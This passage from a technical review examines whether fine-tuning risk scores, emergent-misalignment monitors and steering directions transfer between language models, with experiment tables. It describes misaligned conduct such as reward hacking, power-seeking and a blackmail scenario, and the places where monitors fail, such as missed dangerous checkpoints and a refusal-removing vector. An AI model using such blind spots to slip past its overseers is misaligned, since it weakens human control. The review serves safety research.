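Scores from another part of the model transfer as well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, introduced SQSD (sample-level quantification of safety degradation), which uses changes to the weights instead of activations. (This is a different group from the one behind MDF.)

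They fine-tuned a source model on 3,000 harmful examples and recorded the change in each weight matrix as a danger direction. Training the model to prefer safe answers gave a safety direction. For each harmless example z, they calculated the change ΔWₘ(z) that a single training step would make to weight matrix m, and summed over the matrices:

SQSD(z) = Σₘ (ΔWₘ(z) / ‖ΔWₘ(z)‖) · (Dₘ − Sₘ)

Dₘ and Sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, scaled to length one. A high score means the example pushes the weights towards the harmful model more than towards the safe one.

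There is also an interpretation in terms of text. Let θ be the starting weights, θ′ the weights after the training step, θ* the weights of the harmful model, η the learning rate and L the loss. To a first approximation,

(θ′ − θ) · (θ* − θ) ≈ η · [L(z, θ) − L(z, θ*)]

The right-hand side is positive when the harmful model assigns the example's response a higher probability than the starting model does. Apart from the scaling to length one, SQSD therefore ranks harmless responses by how much more likely a harmful model is to write them than a safe one is.

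The score depends on where the training step starts. For the danger direction, Wang and colleagues used a checkpoint from a trial fine-tuning run where safety was especially sensitive to further change. They usually took the most sensitive checkpoint, but sometimes chose a lower-ranked one because the first did not predict harm consistently. To follow this method, the company would have to fine-tune and test its small model several times before ranking any data.

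For the transfer tests, the researchers sorted the examples into five groups of 1,000 and fine-tuned a separate copy of the target on each. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, on harmful questions. It also includes rankings by the target's own SQSD scores and by a reward model, which rates the text's safety without using the target.

| Target and data | Source of the ranking | Group 1 (riskiest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
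|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | Qwen3-8B | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6 | 27.3 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| | Reward model | 50.7 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 79.6 | 71.1 | 33.6 | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| | Reward model | 67.6 | 43.3 | 18.6 | 37.8 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
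| Qwen3-14B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, Dolly | Qwen3-8B | 28.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly, full fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B with LoRA | 10.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The order holds in all five transfer tests, apart from one tie, but the gap between the riskiest and safest groups shrinks. For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, it falls from 48 points with the model's own scores to 41 with Llama's. For Llama on Dolly, it falls from 75 points with its own scores to 52 with Qwen's. Qwen's scores identified the most dangerous examples for Llama about as well as Llama's own did, but they were worse at identifying the safest, since even the group they ranked safest left Llama at 28%. The two directions used different datasets, so comparing them doesn't show whether Llama or Qwen is the better source of scores.

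Among Qwen models trained on Dolly, the gap is 69 points at 8 billion parameters, 48 at 14 billion and 27 at 32 billion. The larger models may be harder to damage with this data, or the small model's ranking may apply less well to them. Ranking the data with the 32-billion-parameter model's scores would distinguish between these explanations, but the study doesn't include that test.

### Length, format and topic

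A ranking computed with one model may work for another only because it reflects visible features of the text, such as length, format or topic. The reward model's ranking is the same for every target model, so transfer cannot weaken it. On the two cross-family tests, it separates the extreme groups by 44 and 47 points, compared with 41 and 52 for SQSD scores computed with another model. SQSD orders the middle groups better, but most of the contrast between the extremes can be obtained from the text alone.

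The three high-risk examples that Wu and colleagues published are all lists: physical features someone might change, signs that a partner is cheating, and numbered quotations. In two of the three low-risk examples, the writer claims to be a computer model that doesn't dream, or to have no personal opinions. Their three illustrations of masked segments are also lists, of opera arias, burger restaurants and investors. These are only a handful of examples, but they fit an earlier finding. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) found that lists and mathematics problems were common among harmless examples that damage safety, and that random mathematics data did more harm than random examples from more varied instruction datasets.

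However, topic labels don't transfer reliably. When Wu and colleagues trained their four target models on MathInstruct, a mathematics dataset, after removing a random fifth of the examples, HarmBench rates were 3% to 8%. The same procedure with programming data gave rates of 38% to 58%.

Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly by response length and found no consistent relation between length and harm in Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning on the group with the shortest responses, which averaged three tokens, gave an attack success rate of 1.8%. Length can still distort a score. Without the division by ‖ΔWₘ(z)‖, SQSD ranked very short responses first and no longer ordered the groups correctly, because the first and last tokens of a short response have a high loss and there are few other tokens to lower the average.

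In the best-controlled transfer study (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B to score 939,343 training examples by how closely each example's gradient resembled those of unsafe answers. They removed the highest-scoring fifth and trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to each request fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, 38% to 30% for a Llama model and 48% to 41% for an Olmo model.

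When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was used to remove the fifth of the examples it rated least safe, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%, hardly better than with no filter. The gradient filter did better than both this filter and random removal, which is good evidence that its ranking contains more than a judgement of whether the text looks harmful. However, the Qwen model rated the content of each example, such as financial advice without a disclaimer. It didn't rate whether training on the example would weaken refusals, which is closer to the question that Chen and colleagues' text-based forecaster addresses.

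| Study | Random control | Text-only control | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Reward model | Ranking by length on one model |
| Reddy and colleagues | Yes | Language-model judge | Comparison of removed and retained examples |

In the study by Reddy and colleagues, the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 main parts of the dataset, so the filter doesn't simply remove short responses. But none of the three studies compares high- and low-scoring examples of the same length, format and task type. If these matched groups still harmed a new target model by different amounts, the scores would have to reflect something beyond these features.

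A visible feature of the data may also cause the damage to safety. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) describes harmless datasets whose answers share a dominant feature, such as a particular format. It reports that fine-tuning on each such dataset built with a special suffix severely damaged safety. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of immediate compliance. If so, a filter that removes direct answers removes a cause of the damage, and the company has no reason to mind that a text rule could do the same. That possibility does matter for the question of whether the models share internal structure, because a successful text rule would transfer even between models that share none.

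All of these transfer tests measure compliance with harmful requests. None shows that a ranking made with one model predicts emergent misalignment in another. It may not, because Reddy and colleagues found that in misaligned models, the gradients of insecure code resemble those of the model's own harmful answers, but not always those of another model's answers.

### Why the order does not give the amount of harm

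Ranking the examples within a dataset by risk doesn't determine how harmful the whole dataset is. Wu and colleagues' score successfully identifies risky examples within each dataset, but it would have put Alpaca and Dolly in the wrong order. Alpaca has a higher average risk score than Dolly (0.032 compared with 0.029) and nearly three times as many examples, yet training on Dolly did more damage to all four target models on both benchmarks.

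A filter that always removes a fifth of the data also can't show whether the data needed filtering. The harm before filtering doesn't show how much the filter will help, either. With a random fifth removed, Dolly and the programming data led to nearly the same average HarmBench rate, 47% and 46%. Removing the riskiest fifth instead lowered the rate to 18% for Dolly but only to 36% for the programming data.

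The target model and the training settings also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that the same amount of Alpaca data did far more damage to Qwen2.5-7B than to Llama-3-8B. *Unleashing the Unseen* reports that fine-tuning on random harmless data made Llama models somewhat less safe but did not affect GPT-4o's safety. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ reduced the attack success rate for the riskiest group from 71% to 14% but did not change the order of the five groups.

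To find out how much harm remains after filtering, the company would have to test the fine-tuned model or use a detector that measures how much fine-tuning has actually changed the model.

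## Applying a trained detector to models it has not seen

The seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues is a detector of this kind. They built it mainly to monitor further fine-tuning runs of the four models that supplied its calibration data. They also applied it, without refitting, to two larger models that had not contributed to it. This direct test of detector transfer produced one success and one failure.

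### Seven coordinates that every model has

The monitor's input is the drift of a model along seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), sycophancy and confidence. Let h(k) be the model's average activation on the 115 neutral prompts at checkpoint k, h(0) the same average before fine-tuning, and dₜ the unit direction for trait t. The drift along that trait is

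Δₜ = (h(k) − h(0)) · dₜ / ‖h(0)‖

A regression then turns the seven drifts into a predicted EM rate.

Suppose one model's average activation has a length of 400 and fine-tuning moves it 80 units against the harmlessness direction. In another model, the length is 5 and the shift is 1 unit. Dividing the shift by the length gives both models a drift of −0.2, however many coordinates their activations have, so a regression fitted on one model can at least be computed on the other. Researchers link the directions across models by extracting each one from the same text, such as the system prompts and questions used for "harmlessness". A summary built from each model's own statistics has no such link. For example, there is no particular reason for the third principal component in Llama to correspond to the third in Gemma.

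A coordinate with the same name in two models may not measure the same thing, because the trait directions overlap more in some models than in others. The average absolute cosine between two trait directions is 0.42 in Gemma and 0.24 in Qwen, so a drift of 0.2 along one trait would typically shift the coordinate for another by about 0.08 in Gemma and 0.05 in Qwen.

The size of the drift is even less comparable. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, once with answers that encourage recklessness and once with safety-conscious answers that GPT-4o wrote for the same prompts. The table gives the EM rate and the approximate length of the seven-number drift at the end of training.

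| Model | Drift, reckless | Drift, safe | EM rate, reckless | EM rate, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 26.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.41 | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.12 | 21.7% | 0.0% |

Within each model, the reckless answers cause more drift than the safe ones. But Llama drifts further on the safe answers than Mistral does on the reckless ones, so no single drift cut-off could separate the dangerous runs from the safe ones in both models.

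The direction of drift is more consistent across models. Across the calibration runs, a single axis accounts for 78.6% of the variation in the seven numbers. It corresponds roughly to less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. The cosine between each model's own main axis and this common axis ranges from 0.81 (Qwen) to 0.96 (Gemma). The common axis is of limited use for detection because, in Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics moves the model along the same axis as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, only not as far.

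### Results on the four original models

The main test used a separate regression for each of the four models. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms among 251 safe ones. The table compares these results with those from other inputs on the same 468 checkpoints. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and ridge regression is a linear regression that penalises large weights.

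| Input | Regression | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Forest | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Ridge | 16.6 | 21.1 | 0.936 |
| "Evil" persona direction | Ridge | 3.7 | 25.5 | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona direction | Forest | 14.7 | 8.4 | 0.932 |
| Seven main axes of the model's own drift | Ridge | 18.0 | 2.0 | 0.957 |
| Seven main axes of the model's own drift | Forest | 58.5 | 0.0 | 0.941 |
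| Total size of the drift | Forest | 24.0 | 2.0 | 0.959 |
| 256 autoencoder features | Ridge | 31.8 | 19.9 | 0.873 |

The persona direction, computed with Runjin Chen and colleagues' method, is the difference between a model's average activations in evil and in helpful responses. The model's own drift axes extend an idea from Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found a single direction for misalignment by comparing a misaligned model with the original model. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features.

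The full set of traits can separate runs that look the same on a single axis. Two Llama runs ended at almost the same point on the common axis, about 0.49, but their profiles over the seven traits differed. The run trained on insecure code had an EM rate of 4.0%, and the run trained on subtle misinformation had a rate of 29.2%.

These results depend on GPT-4o's grades, so Nghiem and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade the stored answers from the final checkpoint of each of the 36 runs. For every run, the two judges agreed on which side of the 6% threshold the EM rate fell, and their rates had a correlation of 0.97. They agreed less on individual answers, with a Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.69 on whether an answer was misaligned and 0.47 on whether to exclude it. Disagreements on single answers mostly cancel out in a rate. However, the researchers compared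 the judges only on final checkpoints, and a change of judge would matter most partway through a run, when the rate is crossing the threshold.

A separate behavioural test, with 140 prompts covering the seven traits and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, also gave similar labels. The monitor's alarms agreed with a marked drop in the test's safety score at 96.4% of checkpoints. The monitor missed 21% of the checkpoints where Qwen's score had dropped, compared with at most 1.4% for the other three models.

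### Two larger models

For the transfer test, Nghiem and colleagues fitted the regressions on the calibration runs of the four small models and applied them to Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B, which both have 14 billion parameters. They used no labelled runs from either target and kept the 6% threshold. Nine runs on the three held-out datasets gave 117 checkpoints for each target, of which 49 were dangerous in Phi-4 and 55 in Qwen. For comparison, they also fitted the regressions on each target's own calibration runs. GBR stands for gradient-boosted regression, another method based on decision trees.

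| Target | Regression | Missed, fitted on other models (%) | False alarms (%) | AUROC | Missed, fitted on own runs (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Forest | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.992 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| Phi-4 | GBR | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.993 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| Phi-4 | Ridge | 0.0 | 14.7 | 0.989 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 14B | Forest | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.832 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 14B | GBR | 94.5 | 3.2 | 0.722 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
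| Qwen 14B | Ridge | 34.5 | 0.0 | 0.936 | 30.9 | 0.0 |

On Phi-4, whose family was absent from the source models, the transferred monitor missed no dangerous checkpoints. With the forest, it raised only one more false alarm than a monitor fitted on Phi-4 itself. The forest was the best method on the original four models, but it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of Qwen 14B, even though the source models included a smaller model from the same family.

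Ridge regression missed 34.5% of checkpoints (19) when transferred to Qwen 14B, but it also missed 30.9% (17) when fitted on Qwen 14B's own runs. Transfer therefore added only two misses, and the rest probably occurred because the relation isn't linear. Transfer raised the forest's misses from 9 to 55.

### Why a forest fails where a line partly works

A decision tree splits its inputs at cut-offs and predicts the average outcome of the training cases on each side. Here is an invented example with one trait. Source checkpoints with drifts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have EM rates of 1%, 2%, 12% and 21%. A tree that splits at 0.25 predicts 1.5% below the split and 16.5% above it. The best straight line through the same points is

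predicted rate (%) = −8.5 + 70 × drift

Suppose a target model becomes dangerous with less drift, and its checkpoints at 0.18, 0.22 and 0.24 are dangerous. The tree predicts 1.5% for all three and raises no alarm. The line predicts 4.1%, 6.9% and 8.3%, so it misses the first and catches the other two. It also ranks all three above a safe checkpoint at 0.1, while the tree gives all four the same prediction.

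A forest averages many trees with different splits, so its predictions vary a little even in the region where its source cases were safe. This is how it could miss every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen 14B at an alarm threshold of 6% and still have an AUROC of 0.832. With a threshold of 3.5%, it would have caught 62% of them with no false alarms.

It is less clear why Qwen 14B's dangerous checkpoints fell in that region. Nghiem and colleagues suggest geometry as the explanation, because the cosine with the common axis is 0.87 for Phi-4 and 0.82 for Qwen 14B. A difference of 0.05 between two models is weak evidence for this. The size of the drift may matter more. In the sports experiment, the misaligned Qwen 7B had drifted less than the harmless Llama, and a forest fitted on pooled runs has no input that identifies the model, so it cannot treat the same drift differently in each. Qwen 7B also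 added little variety to the pool, because all its dangerous calibration checkpoints came from the bad medical advice dataset.

### What two target models can establish

The detector transferred to Phi-4 without any labelled runs from that family, but failed on Qwen 14B even though the source models included a relative. Two attempts are too few to estimate how often transfer works. With one success, an exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 99%, and the 234 checkpoints don't narrow it because they come from only two models. Both targets are also the same size, so the company can't use them to extrapolate to 70 billion parameters.

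The company would also have trouble noticing that the detector had failed. On Qwen 14B the forest raised no alarm at any checkpoint, but a working detector would also raise none during a harmless run.

Part of the success on Phi-4 may come from the datasets. When Nghiem and colleagues ranked their seven datasets by final EM rate, the order was much the same in all six models. The Spearman correlation with the average of the four small models was at least 0.78 for every model, and between 0.85 and 0.93 for the two larger ones. The figures for the larger models are better evidence, since each small model's own results are part of the average. AlignmentForecastBench left open whether models rank datasets alike, and for these seven they largely do. (There are exceptions. Mistral had nine dangerous checkpoints after training on school mathematics, which is supposed to be the harmless control.)

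This makes a simple rule quite competitive. In the four small models, training on financial advice or subtle misinformation led to misalignment, but training on the number sequences did not. The rule would therefore flag every Phi-4 checkpoint from the first two datasets and none from the third. If the number sequences are harmless in Phi-4 too, the rule misses no misaligned checkpoints and raises false alarms on 29 of the 68 safe ones. Waiting a few steps before the first alarm would remove some of these. The monitor does better, and its task was harder because it was trained without the outcomes of these three datasets in any model. But Nghiem and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so it is hard to know how much of the result on Phi-4 required activations from Phi-4.

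### Recalibration in practice

The simplest repair is to move the alarm threshold without changing the regression. Nghiem and colleagues searched for the threshold that gives the fewest misses while keeping false alarms to 10% or less. On Qwen 14B, the best threshold for the transferred ridge regression was 5%, which reduced misses from 34.5% to 18.2%. For the forest it was 3.5%, which reduced misses from 100% to 38%. On Phi-4, the best threshold for both methods was 7.5%. The threshold therefore had to be lowered for Qwen 14B and raised for Phi-4. The search used the labels of the test runs, so these figures are the best that a new threshold could achieve.

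Refitting the regression works better but takes much more effort. The researchers calibrated each of their original models on 12 runs with 13 checkpoints each. At 72 answers per checkpoint, that is 11,232 answers per model and twice as many calls to the judge. After that, monitoring a checkpoint requires only running the 115 prompts through the model, without generating text. Refitting is therefore more practical for a laboratory that fine-tunes the same model every week than for a company that can afford only one run.

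A detector needs recalibration when the training method changes, even if the model stays the same. Monitors fitted on LoRA runs missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning. The drift pointed in nearly the same direction under both methods, with a median cosine of 0.98 on the dangerous data, but the predicted rates were too low. A threshold of 3.5%, chosen afterwards, would have reduced the forest's miss rate from 21.7% to 8.9%. Over half of the misses came from Qwen on financial advice and Llama on number sequences. Those sequences were harmless to Llama with LoRA but led to an EM rate of 9.3% with full fine-tuning.

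Some differences between models also shrank with full fine-tuning. On subtle misinformation, Qwen's EM rate was 12% to 18% with LoRA but 28% to 34% when all its weights could change, in line with the other three models. Increasing the rank of the LoRA update had a similar effect. In tests on three datasets, Qwen's average EM rate rose from 0% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 128. A model may therefore seem resistant partly because the update was small.

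Harmless drift builds up over longer training. Over 626 steps on ordinary Alpaca data, about five times as many as in the main runs, an alarm based only on movement along the common axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints, though none were dangerous. For each model, the researchers fitted a new classifier that also used the step number and the drift per step, and they added a long harmless run to the calibration data. With the alarm set at a predicted probability of 50% for all four models, the classifiers missed no dangerous checkpoints in long runs on financial advice and raised false alarms only in Gemma, at 2.8% of checkpoints. The range of workable thresholds was narrow, since a 40% threshold flagged a quarter of Qwen's harmless checkpoints and a 60% threshold missed a quarter of Llama's dangerous ones.

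The original monitor never raised an alarm on a model that was misaligned from the start. Nghiem and colleagues merged the result of insecure-code training into Mistral, which gave it an EM rate of about 7%, and then fine-tuned it further. The monitor measures change from the starting point, so it cannot detect harm that is already there. After the researchers extracted new directions and refitted the regression, the monitor raised alarms at every checkpoint for thresholds up to 15%. It became informative only when they raised both the alarm threshold and the definition of "dangerous" to around 22%, where it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others. A behavioural test before fine-tuning is therefore necessary whichever monitor is used.

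### Which traits matter in which model

A regression fitted on several models should transfer best if the same traits are predictive in each. To check this, Nghiem and colleagues removed one trait at a time and measured how much the AUROC fell on datasets left out of the calibration. Gemma's AUROC stayed close to perfect whichever trait they removed, so only the other three models were informative. They ranked the traits in each of these models by how much the AUROC fell, and the median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.04, which is almost no agreement.

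Llama and Qwen agreed more than that median suggests, with a correlation of 0.68, while the correlation between Mistral and either of them was close to zero. Honesty was the most important trait in Mistral and the second least important in the other two. Three models are too few to tell whether Mistral is unusual or Llama and Qwen happen to be similar.

The traits also overlap so much that their order of importance may reveal little about a model's internals. A monitor that used honesty alone, refitted for each model, missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints in the main test. When several traits carry nearly the same information, chance variation in the calibration data can determine which one a forest relies on. This is still a problem for transfer, because that trait may track misalignment less closely in the target model than in the source models.

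### What such detectors read

A detector can separate dangerous models from safe ones using an incidental feature, such as the style of the fine-tuning data. It would then transfer only to models that share that feature.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor for reward hacking, in which a model exploits how its answers are scored instead of doing the task. They trained two LoRA adapters for each of three base models (Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), one on ordinary Alpaca instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. Autoencoders turn the activations in the last four layers into features. A logistic regression for each layer then estimates the probability that each token comes from the reward-hacking adapter. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and flags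 the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

The monitor also worked on adapters it had not seen, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward-hacking data, but these were all fine-tunes of the same base model. Wilhelm and colleagues refitted the autoencoders and classifiers for each of the three base models. They therefore replicated the method on each model, but did not test whether a monitor fitted on Llama works on Qwen.

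The training labels record which adapter wrote a token, regardless of whether the answer was a hack, so a classifier could do well on them by recognising the style of the reward-hacking dataset. To test the monitor against actual behaviour, the researchers compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's judgement of the answers. The F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.96 for adapters trained on any reward-hacking data. This score combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags. The monitor's output therefore tracks behaviour, though the study did not compare it with a classifier that reads only the text.

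The signal also appears at different times in different models. When the models reasoned step by step, the signal in Llama was strongest early and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, the pattern depended on the share of reward-hacking data. A monitor tuned to stop Llama early would probably react too late in Qwen, even if the two models represented reward hacking in the same way.

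*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) reports three negative results on whether internal signals can predict a harmful act before the model commits it. The researchers tested a different method on each of three models and did not transfer any method from one model to another.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original (AUROC 1.000). But it did not cross its alarm threshold in any of 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in any of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe opening written by the researchers. In Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers on the last token of such openings identified the subject of the prompt almost perfectly (0.999) but were much worse at predicting what the model would do next (0.801). Their accuracy at that prediction was only 5.1 percentage points above always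 guessing the more common outcome. Classifiers trained on one subject and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six pairings.

The Gemma-3-27B experiment used emotion directions in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The projections onto these directions fit the scene, but the results of steering with unrelated directions, such as those for cats and the weather, weakened the evidence that the emotion directions had a specific effect.

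These results matter less for the seven-trait monitor in one respect, because it uses the same neutral prompts at every checkpoint, so a change in the situation can't cause an alarm. The Qwen result is more worrying because a direction may detect that a model has been fine-tuned without indicating what the model is about to do.

The extreme-sports experiment of Nghiem and colleagues addresses this concern, since its safe and reckless runs involve equal amounts of fine-tuning on the same prompts. At the end of training, the monitor flagged 10 of the 12 reckless runs and none of the 12 safe ones. Both misses were in Qwen. So the monitor detects more than whether a model has been fine-tuned, at least when the regression is fitted on each model's own runs.

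The researchers did not run this control on the two 14-billion-parameter models. The only test data for those models that was likely to be harmless was the number sequences, which caused little drift in the smaller models. The transferred forest's 7.4% false alarm rate on Phi-4 could therefore be higher on harmless data that causes more drift.

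## Translating directions between models and testing them by intervention

The seven-trait monitor transfers only a regression from one model to another, whereas direction transfer translates the direction itself. A translated direction that works in the target model is evidence of shared structure only if it has a larger effect than any other change of the same size would.

### Fitting the map

Let h_A(x) and h_B(x) be the activations of models A and B on the same text x, each at a chosen layer. To fit the map, researchers find the matrix M and the offset b that minimise

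Σₓ ‖h_B(x) − M h_A(x) − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The first term is the map's error. The second is a ridge penalty, which keeps the entries of M small so that the map doesn't fit noise. Researchers can choose the penalty's strength, α, by checking the error on texts they left out of the fit.

Fitting the map requires many texts, because each coordinate of h_B needs its own regression, with one unknown for every coordinate of h_A. If the activations have 4,000 coordinates and there are 100 texts, infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly, whether or not the models have anything in common. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 passages from Wikipedia and used another 3,200 to choose α.

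### Why a steering vector and a probe need different rules

A steering vector v is added to an activation, while a probe w maps an activation h to the score w · h. Suppose the two models' activations are related exactly by h_B = M h_A, where M is invertible.

Adding v in model A changes h_A to h_A + v. The matching activation in model B is

M(h_A + v) = M h_A + Mv

so the push becomes Mv. An offset b would appear both before and after the push, and would therefore cancel.

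For the probe, the aim is to get the same score from h_B as w gives on h_A. Substituting h_A = M⁻¹h_B gives

w · h_A = w · (M⁻¹h_B) = (M⁻ᵀw) · h_B

so the probe becomes M⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of M times w.

These can be very different vectors. Let M = diag(10, 1), which means that model B stores the first coordinate ten times larger than model A and the second unchanged, and let v = w = (1, 1). The steering vector becomes (10, 1) and the probe becomes (0.1, 1). Their cosine is

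(10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) / (√101 × √1.01) ≈ 0.20

so two identical directions in model A are almost at right angles in model B. A push has to be ten times larger on the first coordinate to have the same effect, whereas a probe has to give that coordinate a tenth of the weight to produce the same score. An activation of (3, 2) in model A scores 5. In model B it is (30, 2), and the correct probe still gives 3 + 2 = 5. Using the steering vector as a probe gives 302, nearly all of it from the first coordinate.

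The two rules agree for a rotation because M⁻ᵀ then equals M.

In practice, the map between two models usually has no inverse because their activations differ in length. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit a second map N in the opposite direction, so that h_A ≈ N h_B + c, and translate the probe as Nᵀw. In effect, they convert the target's activation into the source's space and apply the original probe there. The company would therefore fit a map from the large model to the small one, even though it is transferring the direction from the small model to the large one.

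### Testing both rules across three families

Sadeghi and Becker tested the rules on every ordered pair of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions and measured how much steering increased the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured the shift from negative to positive words. Strong enough steering changes almost anything, so they compared steering vectors at strengths that produced the same side effect, defined as the average change in next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

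The best probe and the best steering vector differ even inside one model. The researchers compared directions of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two class averages, Σ the covariance within the classes and I the identity matrix. A large λ gives the plain mean difference, and a smaller one gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each class.

Suppose the class averages differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 100 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. The mean difference weights both coordinates equally, even though the first is much noisier. If the activations are normally distributed and the coordinates are independent within each class, the mean-difference direction has an AUROC of only 0.56. Dividing each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance gives the direction (0.01, 1), which has an AUROC of 0.76.

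In the experiments, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness was barely better than guessing as a probe, yet it still steered the model. Directions near the best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Many predictors of fine-tuning risk read activations along a plain mean difference, so adjusting for variation within the classes could probably improve some of them.

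The next table shows how well translated directions worked, as a percentage of what the target's own direction achieved. For probes, the percentage compares only the part of the AUROC above 0.5. Each direction appears once with the correct rule and once with the rule meant for the other use.

| Concept | Source and target | Probe, correct rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, wrong rule |
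|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama to Qwen | 81 | 62 | 64 | 61 |
| | Llama to Gemma | 89 | 10 | 44 | 30 |
| | Qwen to Llama | 83 | 74 | 54 | 39 |
| | Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 10 | 53 | 21 |
| | Gemma to Llama | 91 | 83 | 62 | −13 |
| | Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 87 | 69 | −3 |
| Sentiment | Llama to Qwen | 89 | 84 | 93 | 85 |
| | Llama to Gemma | 86 | −10 | 72 | 32 |
| | Qwen to Llama | 91 | 86 | 65 | 45 |
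| | Qwen to Gemma | 91 | 17 | 70 | 28 |
| | Gemma to Llama | 91 | 86 | 70 | 5 |
| | Gemma to Qwen | 91 | 85 | 81 | 7 |

The correct rule performed best in all 24 comparisons. With it, translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's performance above chance. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, keeping 85% means an AUROC of 0.90, which is impressive for a direction translated from a different model family using a map fitted on unrelated text.

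Steering vectors lost more in translation than probes did in 11 of the 12 pairs, but the two percentages measure different things, and an AUROC near its maximum can barely fall even when a probe separates the classes less well. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also measured the distance between the two classes relative to the spread within each class. Translated probes kept only 65% to 79% of this separation, and they beat steering in 9 pairs. Under the thresholds the researchers had set in advance, 9 of the 12 pairs were inconclusive. The pairs share three models, so a peculiarity of Gemma would affect 8 of the 12.

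Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% in the texts about truthfulness or sentiment.

A translated direction can also work without resembling the target model's own direction. For sentiment, the steering vectors translated into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of Gemma's mean difference seems to be unrelated to sentiment. A low cosine between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they have different effects.

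These results support using a direction from one model to read a concept in another, at least for truthfulness and sentiment in models of similar size. Directions for fine-tuning risk could be harder to translate because they have to separate responses by how training on them would affect a model, which is subtler than whether a review is positive.

### Steering a larger relative

Earlier work mostly translated directions between models of the same family. Bello and colleagues fitted a map from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B on 10 million tokens of general text and tested it on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism and short-sightedness. For each set, they steered Gemma 9B once with its own vector and once with the small model's translated vector, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer over the other each time. The average correlations between the preferences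 under the two vectors were between 0.73 and 0.98.

This measure overstates how well the translated vectors work. Both sets of answers come from the same model and the same questions, so the correlation would be 1 even without steering. Correlating each set's changes from the unsteered answers would be a stricter test.

Bello and colleagues also translated a vector that removes refusals, and found that it worked about as well as Gemma 9B's own vector. They used only 15 answers at each steering strength, so the standard error can be as high as 13 percentage points. Their formula adds the map's offset to the translated vector, although the offset should cancel. If the offset is large, translated vectors for quite different behaviours would be similar.

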